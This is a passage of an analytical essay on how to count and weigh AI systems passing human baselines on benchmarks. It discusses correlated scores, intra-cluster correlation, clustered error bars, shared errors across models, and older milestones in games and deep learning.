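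The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a looser rule and found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three factors exceed chance.

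In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred one with a general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark, which fitted better than a general ability alone. Models tuned to follow instructions were stronger on the IFEval factor and weaker on the MuSR factor, although the MuSR result was much less stable. If such trade-offs are real, one training decision can lead models to pass the human baseline sooner on one test and later on another.

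Three further studies help show how much the result depends on the tests and models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, *CogBattery* (2026) gave models the kind of tasks psychologists give people, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from different periods.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest component or factor |
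|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 71% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | psychological tasks | 39% |

The lowest figure comes from the tasks least like ordinary AI benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt that the higher figures would hold for every human skill, since companies choose and train for many of the ordinary benchmarks.

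Krakauer's 90% also does not show a possible change over time. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The later group has only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

The data in these studies overlap considerably. Kearns, Sha and Zhao, and Hardy and colleagues all used the same version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and two of the studies in the table used scores from Artificial Analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Many of the leaderboard's entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so even 4,576 models provide far fewer than 4,576 independent observations.

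### What the correlations overstate

Mixing old and new models in one study raises the correlations between benchmark scores, because newer models do better on almost any test. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

Suppose half the models in a study are old and average 20% on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 80%. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the correlation between the tests will be 0.9, entirely because of the gap between old and new models.

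Such a correlation need not mean that progress on one test depends on progress on the other. If two companies with no contact build a chess engine and a translation system, and both systems improve every year, their yearly scores will have a rank correlation of +1. But the translation system would have been no better if the chess company had worked twice as fast. Estimating AI's speed requires knowing whether whatever speeds up one skill also speeds up the other, which cannot be inferred just from both scores rising.

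Researchers have tried to remove the common trend in scores that comes from model size or release date. Kearns subtracted the scores that a model's size would predict, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu subtracted the effect of release date, and the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of about 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *CogBattery* removed the effect of size, and the largest component's share fell from 39% to 27%.

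These corrections can remove too much. If a larger training run raises a model's scores in both law and chemistry, the size of the run is a shared cause of those scores, and subtracting its effect hides real dependence. The uncorrected figures overstate dependence, because any two skills that improved over the same years look related.

The choice of models can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Sha and Zhao compared MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with MuSR, which tests reasoning through stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, they found a rank correlation of +0.50, so models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. The correlation was −0.64 in a subset of 188 models that had more detailed published scores and included a larger share of well-known models.

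Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. Adjusting for size still leaves the correlation at +0.32 in the full group and −0.63 in the subset, so size cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that how the subset was selected or differences in training style may also contribute. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was much more stable, at 0.88 or higher in all seven groups of models they checked.

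### From scores to crossings

None of these studies measured whether crossing dates or traversal times are correlated. They compared the scores of different models, and scores on two tests can be highly correlated even when the traversal times are very different. The table below gives invented scores for the best model in each of six years. On both tests, the low human level is 25% and the high human level is 55%.

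| Test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 24% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Both tests rank the six models identically, so their rank correlation is +1, and AI crosses the high level on both in year 5. But the traversal takes three years on test A, from year 2 to year 5, and only one year on test B. If the high level on test B were 75% instead, AI would cross it in year 6, and the correlation would be the same. Crossings depend on where the human scores lie, and those scores are not used to calculate the correlation.

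A weak correlation between scores on two tests does not prove that the crossings are independent. The tests can rank models from the same month in unrelated orders and still have identical traversal times if the same two releases mark the low and high levels on both.

Measuring the dependence directly is harder than correlating scores, because AI first passes each baseline only once, and a correlation can't be calculated from one date for law and one for chemistry. Researchers would need traversal times for many tests, and a record of which releases marked the start and end of each. They could then check whether traversal times that end with the same release are more alike than those that end with different ones. The share of the variation that lies between releases would be the intra-cluster correlation, which is needed to calculate how many independent observations a set of crossings is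 equivalent to.

Researchers could also date each developer's own crossings, even when another company crossed first. With ten developers and thirty tests, they could see whether a company that moves quickly from the low to the high level in law also does so in chemistry. Developers copy and learn from one another, so the ten histories would not be independent, but they would allow more comparisons than a single list of first crossings.

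Either approach would need low and high human scores from the same questions the models answer. Researchers would also need to choose the tests before seeing the results and give every model the same prompts. They should keep the tests on which AI has not yet reached the high level, because dropping them would bias the results toward short traversals. Where the earliest model tested is already above the low level, researchers know only that the traversal took longer than the recorded time. Filling these gaps would require rerunning many old models.

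## How many independent observations a set of crossings contains

Crossing times differ for two reasons. Some releases do well on nearly everything, perhaps because the training run was unusually large, and within a single release some tasks will have taken AI longer than others. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* separates the same two sources of variation for individuals grouped into farms, households or villages. The larger the share of the variation that comes from the release, the fewer independent observations a batch of crossings contains.

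### The formula

Suppose k releases each complete m traversals. The traversal time on task j, completed by release i, is

y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

- μ is the average traversal time over all releases and tasks of this kind, including those outside the sample.
- u_i is how far the average for release i lies above or below μ. Its variance, the average squared distance from zero, is σ²_between.
- e_ij is how far task j lies above or below the average for its release. Its variance is σ²_within.

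Assume for now that the releases are independent of one another, and that the e_ij are too. The average of n independent quantities has a variance n times smaller than that of one. The sample contains k different values of u and km different values of e, so the average of all km traversal times has variance

σ²_between/k + σ²_within/(km).

Testing the same releases on more tasks raises m, which appears only in the within-release term, so the peculiarities of individual tasks average out. But if one training run went unusually well, that affects every result for that release, and averaging thirty of those results doesn't reduce the effect. Only testing more releases can shrink the between-release term.

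The intra-cluster correlation is the between-release share of the total variance:

ρ = σ²_between/(σ²_between + σ²_within).

Writing σ² for the total, σ²_between equals ρσ² and σ²_within equals (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these gives

variance of the average = (σ²/km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If all km traversal times were independent, the variance would be just σ²/km. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of traversals by it gives the effective number of observations:

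effective number = km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, every traversal counts in full. When ρ is 1, each release counts once, however many tests it took. (The formula for effective dimensionality looks similar, but it squares the correlation and measures how many separate ways models differ.)

A small ρ can still matter in a large cluster. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which ρ = 0.01. With 10 observations per cluster, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate, is only 4% larger than it would be if the observations were independent. It is 41% larger with 100 observations per cluster and more than three times as large with 1,000.

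### Some worked cases

Take thirty crossings by one release and assume that ρ is 0.73. The effective number is

30/(1 + 29 × 0.73) = 30/22.17 = 1.35.

Adding more tests would hardly raise the effective number for one release, which approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, here 1.37, as m grows. The number is above 1 because a single crossing reflects the peculiarities of its task as well as those of the release, and thirty crossings average out the effects of the individual tasks.

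Forty crossings spread evenly over four releases, with ρ = 0.7, count as 40/7.3, or 5.5 independent observations. Doubling the number of tests per release would raise that to 5.6, while doubling the number of releases would raise it to 11. The table gives the effective number for forty crossings under other assumptions.

| How the forty crossings are spread | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
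| 1 release, 40 crossings | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 releases, 10 crossings each | 21.1 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 releases, 4 crossings each | 30.8 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| 40 releases, 1 crossing each | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes trials that could include only the clinics that agreed to take part, and in which recruiting more patients at each clinic added limited precision. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per treatment cannot have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation if ρ is above 0.079, no matter how many patients are in each cluster.

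Real lists of crossings are also uneven. If cluster i has m_i crossings and there are N in total, m in the design effect becomes Σm_i²/N, which large clusters dominate. Suppose a list has five older single-task systems with one crossing each and one release with 35, all six systems are independent, and ρ is 0.7. Weighting all 40 crossings equally gives an effective number of 1.8. The five older systems alone would count as 5, so adding the release makes the average less precise. Averaging the release's 35 results first, and then weighting the six systems equally, raises the effective number to 6.3, so the release does contain some information.

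The formula can also be solved for ρ. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* guesses that 20 benchmarks might be worth 3 data points. If the 20 form one cluster, then 20/(1 + 19ρ) = 3, so ρ is about 0.30. With a ρ of 0.73, the same benchmarks would be worth 1.3 data points.

All these values of ρ are illustrative. The 0.73 comes from correlations between benchmark scores, and nobody has measured ρ for traversal times. The calculations show how fast the effective number of observations falls as ρ rises, but not whether that number is 1.35 or 3 for any actual batch.

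### What a single release leaves unknown

Suppose one release completes thirty traversals, which average 14 months with a standard deviation of 4 months. The usual calculation divides 4 by √30 to get a standard error of 0.73 months, which suggests a 95% margin of error of about a month and a half either way.

The standard deviation of 4 months measures only how much tasks differ within this release. If the averages for different releases have a standard deviation of 6 months, the standard error for AI in general is √(6² + 4²/30), or 6.0 months, about eight times the 0.7 months calculated from task differences alone. A compiler can't estimate the 6 months from these thirty results, because they all come from one release, and an unusually fast training run would produce the same data as a fast average for all AI. The compiler has to estimate it from other releases or assume it.

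Close agreement among the thirty crossings misleads a careless reader further, because it narrows the usual margin of error but may only mean that the shared cause was strong.

### An old problem in other fields

Francis Galton raised a version of the independence objection in 1888, just after the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among about 350 peoples. *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* counted how often customs occurred together. More than thirty peoples named parents after their child, so that a man might be "father of Mary". Husbands also avoided their wives' relatives in fourteen of these peoples, where Tylor expected about four by chance. He wanted to use such counts to infer causes that act on people everywhere.

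Galton worried that peoples might share customs because one had borrowed them from another, or because both had inherited them. *Parasites and politics* paraphrases him as saying that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of the original. If ten of Tylor's fourteen peoples had inherited both customs from one ancestral people, he would have had five independent cases. A release's crossings also have a common ancestor, which is much easier to identify than the ancestor of a Polynesian or Bantu custom.

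Researchers know about this problem but often don't correct for it. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited articles that compare countries. Only 42% of those on economic development and 8% of those on cultural values included any analysis that allowed for similarities between related or neighbouring countries. It also simulated pairs of variables that had no causal link but were strongly similar among neighbouring countries. Ordinary regressions reported a link up to 77% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

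Ecologists call a related mistake pseudoreplication, a term from Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). In one of his examples, a researcher compares how fast maple leaves rot at two depths on a lake bottom, putting eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at another spot 10 metres deep. A statistical test can show that leaves rot faster at one spot than at the other, but not that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

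Hurlbert found errors of this kind in 27% of 176 field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. He attributed the errors to a mismatch between the data and the claim. Eight bags at one spot are good evidence about that spot. Similarly, if a compiler tests one model from each of two companies on eight benchmarks, a clear difference shows that the two models differ, but a claim about the companies would need several models from each.

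*An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables on Micro Unit* (Moulton, 1990) is the standard warning in economics against treating grouped records as independent. Economists often combine records of individual workers with facts about the workers' industry or state to estimate, for example, how a state's policies affect wages. Thousands of workers may share one state's policy and its local economic conditions. An ordinary regression treats their unexplained differences as independent, so its standard errors are far too small. A release date is like a state policy because all of a release's crossings share it.

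### Error bars on AI tests

AI researchers have started to use the economists' correction, though for a different kind of cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in related groups. DROP and RACE-H, for example, include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes the same school mathematics problems in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong.

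The clustered standard error adjusts the ordinary one for the tendency of scores in the same group to fall on the same side of the average. It equals the ordinary standard error if scores within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one observation if they are identical. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models. The last column below divides the number of questions by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

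| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The choice between ordinary and clustered standard errors can change whether researchers conclude that a crossing happened. Suppose people's score on DROP is known exactly and a model scores one point higher. The model is more than two standard errors ahead by the ordinary calculation, which most researchers would accept as a real difference, but less than one standard error ahead by the clustered calculation.

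Miller's clusters are groups of questions within one test, all answered by the same model. His error bars show how much that model's score might change with other questions of the same kind, but not how much the result might change with another release. Someone compiling thirty scores could therefore put a correct error bar on each and still count one release thirty times.

Software for these corrections has the same scope. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a program that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters, such as questions about one passage or repeated answers to one question. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated answers, but it came from questions that shared a passage.

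### Too few releases to correct for

Using the same method with releases as the clusters requires many releases, because a clustered standard error estimates how much clusters vary by comparing the ones in the sample. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (a different Miller) warn in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2008) that with only five to thirty clusters, standard tests can too often detect effects that aren't there. A list of AI milestones may have fewer than five releases that contribute large batches of crossings.

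If four releases have ten crossings each and the four release averages come from a normal distribution, a 95% margin based on those averages should extend 3.18 standard errors on each side. The familiar 1.96 is right only for large samples, and here it would miss the true average about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Very unequal clusters, such as a chess engine with one crossing and a language model with thirty, can raise the error rate further.

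The usual formula fails when there is only one release. It adds up the observations' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, then squares each total. With only one cluster, the deviations cancel, so the standard error comes out as zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty.

Cameron and colleagues studied a remedy that uses the bootstrap, a way of simulating many new samples from the one at hand. Cheah (2009), in *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?*, revisited Moulton's problem and found that tests with the clustering correction still rejected true hypotheses more often than multilevel models did. Multilevel models, like the equation for y_ij above, explicitly estimate the variation between and within clusters. The bootstrap or a multilevel model may improve an estimate based on a dozen releases, but neither can estimate how releases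 differ when the sample contains only one.

### Is breadth the real finding?

People who point to long lists of crossings can reasonably object that counting thirty crossings by one model as 1.35 observations seems to ignore the most important thing about them, their breadth. A model that passes human baselines in law, chemistry and medicine on one day has done something no earlier system did. A chess engine, for example, could never have passed a bar exam. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly suggests in a footnote that if narrow tests of different abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems and remembering facts, showed big jumps at the same time, there might be more reason to think that progress was speeding up.

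The reply is right that breadth is a finding, and anyone who wants to know what a model can do should count the tests separately. Suppose a researcher draws forty tasks at random from a large collection of professional work and a model matches people on thirty. The best estimate is that it matches them on 75% of the collection, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With only four tasks, the standard error would be about 22 points. Each test has added information, even though one training run produced all the results. (The tasks do have to be a fair sample, which the benchmarks in a launch announcement are not.)

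Using many baselines also reduces the effect of flukes. A leaked test or a badly chosen group of people might explain one crossing, but thirty crossings are unlikely to share the same isolated problem. The formula already includes this benefit in the within-release term, which shrinks as crossings are added. Adding crossings does not reduce the effect of a fast training run that affected all thirty.

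In the earlier example, the usefulness of the same thirty crossings depends on the question. As before, the standard deviation is 4 months among tasks within a release and an assumed 6 months among releases. The table gives the typical error of an estimate based on one crossing or on all thirty.

| What someone wants to estimate | From one traversal | From thirty traversals by one release |
|---|---|---|
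| This release's average over all tasks of this kind | 4.0 months | 0.7 months |
| One more traversal completed by this release | 5.7 months | 4.1 months |
| The average over all releases | 7.2 months | 6.0 months |
| One traversal completed by a future release | 10.2 months | 9.4 months |

The thirty traversals count as thirty observations for estimating this release's own average, but only 1.4 for estimating the average over all releases. The bottom row applies to predicting how quickly AI will cross the human range on a task it hasn't yet mastered, or how quickly the next generation will do so. For those predictions, 29 extra tests reduce the typical error by less than a tenth.

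If unrelated skills passed their human baselines together in this model, they may well do so in later ones, so a forecaster should expect crossings to keep arriving in batches. But the more strongly one shared ability explains the batch, the higher ρ is likely to be, and the less a forecaster can learn from the batch about the speed of progress in general. Simultaneous jumps on different tests are better evidence that something real changed than a jump on one test, but they are still evidence of only one change.

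### When no correction is needed

Applying a correction wherever observations look related can also be a mistake. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the data alone cannot settle whether to correct. Researchers also need to know how the sample arose and which population they want to describe. In the case that matters most here, a correction is justified if that population contains clusters that are missing from the sample. (Abadie and colleagues give a separate reason for experiments in which whole clusters receive a treatment together.)

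They illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The sample is a random 1% of the population, and each person's chance of treatment does not depend on their cluster. The clustered standard error is 0.100 and the ordinary one is 0.004.

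The ordinary standard error is right because the sample includes all 100 clusters that exist. The clustered standard error is about 25 times too large. It would be suitable if the 100 clusters were a small sample from thousands, since another sample might then contain more clusters in which the treatment helped.

Whether this rule calls for a correction depends on how the list of AI crossings is used. A historian who wants the average traversal time for releases from 2023 to 2026, and has every relevant release from those years, is missing no clusters, but a forecaster who uses the same list to predict traversal times in 2028 is missing every cluster of interest. The forecaster needs at least the correction, which assumes that future releases come from the same population as past ones, and AI development may have changed by then.

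Describing a fixed list of benchmarks does not require an effective number of independent observations. If a model scores above the human baseline on 30 of 40 named benchmarks, the count is 30 however closely the benchmarks are related, though Miller's error bars still matter for scores close to a baseline. The average traversal time for those 30 is also just a fact about them. Clustering becomes a problem when the compiler generalizes from "these thirty traversals averaged 14 months" to "AI now crosses the human range in about 14 months", because the second claim covers systems and tasks that are not on the list.

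## Dependence between releases and among older milestones

Counting each release once stops a model with thirty crossings from outweighing a chess engine with one. But it still treats releases as independent, as do the calculations above. GPT-5 came from the same company as GPT-4, and rival companies read the same papers and buy similar chips. The programs that mastered chess, draughts and Go may also have had causes in common.

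### Levels of shared causes

| Level | What crossings can have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | wording, answer key | a wrong answer key costs every good model a mark |
| Benchmark | question writers, format, the people who set the human score | a careless group of volunteers makes the human score easy to beat |
| Release | weights, training run, date | GPT-4's results in law and biology |
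| Model family | design, training data, earlier versions | Alibaba's Qwen models of different sizes |
| Developer | budget, staff, priorities | OpenAI's successive GPT models |
| Period | published methods, chips, public data | language models of the mid-2020s |

Questions belong to benchmarks, and releases belong to families and developers, but many releases take the same benchmark, so the levels don't form a single hierarchy. Two crossings can therefore be dependent because the same model made both or because both used the same test. In a list of first crossings, sharing a test matters mainly when the compiler enters several baselines for one test, such as GPQA's two expert scores. It matters much more in a list that records when each developer passed each baseline.

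### Models that struggle with the same tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the research organisation METR tested 16 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. To measure how much the models resembled each other, METR correlated each pair's success rates across the tasks. The average correlation was about 0.73.

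Epoch AI also reported 0.73, as did Ilić and Gignac, but the match with METR's figure is a coincidence. Their figures show that models good at one test tend to be good at another, whereas METR's shows that tasks hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

Part of METR's correlation is little evidence of how companies build models, because any two solvers, including two people, will probably do better on a three-second multiple-choice question than on an eight-hour programming project. Kwa and colleagues also measured how far each success rate differed from the one they would expect given the task's length and the model's ability. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, against 0.71 for the raw success rates in that analysis. So the models shared strengths and weaknesses that task length doesn't explain. However, all of them came from OpenAI or Anthropic,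 and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. The correlation might be lower across a wider range of developers.

The releases' results also depend on the same choice of tasks. If METR had happened to pick tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model would have looked more capable. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the trend across models than about any one model's position on it. They calculated the trend's margin of error by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. This accounts for dependence among tasks, but it doesn't show how the trend might change with a different set of releases.

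### The same wrong answers from different companies

Two good models will agree on many questions because both are right. Their mistakes are better evidence of dependence, since a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

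Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when both the company and the design were different. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Treating their results as independent because they came from different developers would mean counting nearly the same answers twice.

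Models can pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) calculates chance agreement for each pair among 38 models using how often the other 36 picked the same wrong answer. Agreement was still above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar.

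Tieman and Markou's data were also clustered. Their 38 models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling models rather than pairs.

Models from different developers seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models, each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Dependence between developers may therefore be greatest among the leading models, which are the first to pass human baselines.

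Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put such correlations into the formula for the effective number of observations. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these errors are debatable, since people often disagree about such sentences.

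*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

None of these figures is a correlation between crossing dates. If two companies' models miss the same questions, the second company's model will probably pass mostly the same benchmarks as the first once it is equally capable. Its results then add little evidence about which skills go together, but they can still add some about speed, because the second company might have reached that level two months or two years later.

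### How developers come to resemble each other

Companies draw much of their training text from the same public web pages. They also copy each other's methods. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon released models that did the same. Researchers and engineers also move between companies and take their experience with them.

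A company can also train its model on another model's outputs. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep such copying from distorting their results, but this doesn't rule out copying between companies. Their study and Kim's show that models make similar errors, but not how much each route contributes to the similarity.

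These routes to dependence affect estimates of speed differently. If two companies use the same web pages, the quality of that text affects both. If one company trains on the other's outputs, its progress depends directly on its rival's, and its passing a human baseline may be better evidence of how fast companies copy than of how fast AI can advance independently.

### What another developer's release adds

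Suppose OpenAI's model scores above the human median on a law exam and Anthropic's does so three months later. The second result is a partial replication of the first. It makes explanations specific to OpenAI less likely, such as a leak of the exam into OpenAI's private training data, a lucky training run or a generous grader at OpenAI. It does little to rule out explanations that could apply to both results, such as a leak of the exam onto the public web, an unusually weak group of human candidates or a new type of chip that both companies bought.

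Studies of errors support the view that the dependence between models is partial. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. The gap was smaller in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

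A model's family name is not always a good guide to which other models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family were closer to those of a large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen model's errors were. This is only one comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that results from two companies' models are independent.

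The previous section's example can show how much replication might help. Traversal times there had an assumed standard deviation of 4 months among tasks within a release and 6 months among releases. Suppose also that half the variance among releases comes from conditions that affect every release of the period, such as the supply of chips. The table gives the typical error in estimating AI's average traversal time with thirty traversals per release.

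| Number of releases | If releases are independent | If half their variance is common to the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 | 4.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 5 | 2.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 10 | 1.9 months | 4.5 months |

With the common cause, adding more releases from the same period cannot bring the error below 4.2 months. The "half" is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. The share matters only for generalising beyond the period.

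A list of first crossings discards most of this replication, because it leaves out every developer that came second.

### Are the old games separate evidence?

Grace raised a similar doubt about the older milestones in 2015. Grace noted that programs for chess, Go, poker and backgammon used different algorithms, but that the problems were similar enough that they "could easily all be exceptions". All four are games with fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can practise them as often as its developers want. If AI crosses the human range at an unusual pace in such games, adding a fifth game won't show that the pace is unusual.

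Some of the algorithms were similar too. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Deep Blue and the later chess champion Stockfish as having very similar designs. Both search possible moves with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the decision, and both score positions using features that people chose. The strongest programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, worked in much the same way, and the draughts program Chinook also used alpha-beta search.

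These programs still had less in common than GPT-4's exam results do. Different teams wrote them over several decades, and each had its own code and knowledge of its game. A mistake in Chinook's draughts knowledge could not have weakened Deep Blue.

### One algorithm, many trained systems

Some systems fall between a chess engine and a language model because they use one algorithm for many tasks but train separately on each. An early example is DQN, which DeepMind described in 2015. It learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a new network for each.

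Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains the scale for DQN's results, where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games. DeepMind called that comparable to human performance, but only a score above 100% counts as a crossing here.

Five years later, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of a larger Atari set. At most five of these results were first crossings, because an earlier DeepMind system, R2D2, had already passed the other 52 baselines. Someone compiling first crossings from the headline alone could overcount them by a factor of more than ten.

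Agent57's training record also shows how much tasks can differ even with one algorithm. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for the last one, *Skiing*, where the reward comes only at the end and it is hard to learn which early moves mattered. All 57 results have the same publication date, so the dates don't show this spread. Earlier systems were uneven too. MuZero passed 51 baselines but did no better than random play on *Venture*.

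AlphaZero, described by Silver and colleagues, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of randomness, but again trained a separate copy for each. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no chess games to Stockfish, lost eight shogi games to the champion program Elmo, and won 60 Go games against an earlier DeepMind program.

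AlphaZero supports Grace's doubt, even though it was not the first program to surpass people at any of the three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, concludes from AlphaZero that the games are similar enough for the same kind of program to play all three. If one method can master them all, progress in each game may have faced the same obstacles.

When systems share an algorithm but not their weights, their results are partly dependent. A failed training run on one game does not affect the others, but a weakness in the algorithm, such as difficulty with delayed rewards, can lower scores on every game with that feature. Different systems can also share developers. Four AlphaZero authors had also worked on DQN.

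### Deep learning and faster hardware

In 2012 a neural network with many layers won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and researchers in other fields quickly adopted the approach, known as deep learning. In 2015 image classification systems passed the trained human baseline. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that a speech recognition system matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The system used several networks, some with designs borrowed from image recognition. Google's 2016 system for diabetic retinopathy started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. These results all came from one change of method, although a compiler could list them as separate successes in vision, speech and medicine.

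Better hardware is a common cause of older milestones. Grace suggested in 2015 that it might have driven most of the progress in both chess and Go. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, the share ranged from 49% to 94%.

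The 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution. Later chess programs had both faster computers and better algorithms, so a simple comparison can attribute the effect of one to the other. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Still, if chips had improved at half the rate, the chess, draughts and Go programs would all have taken longer to cross the human range.

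### Choosing the level

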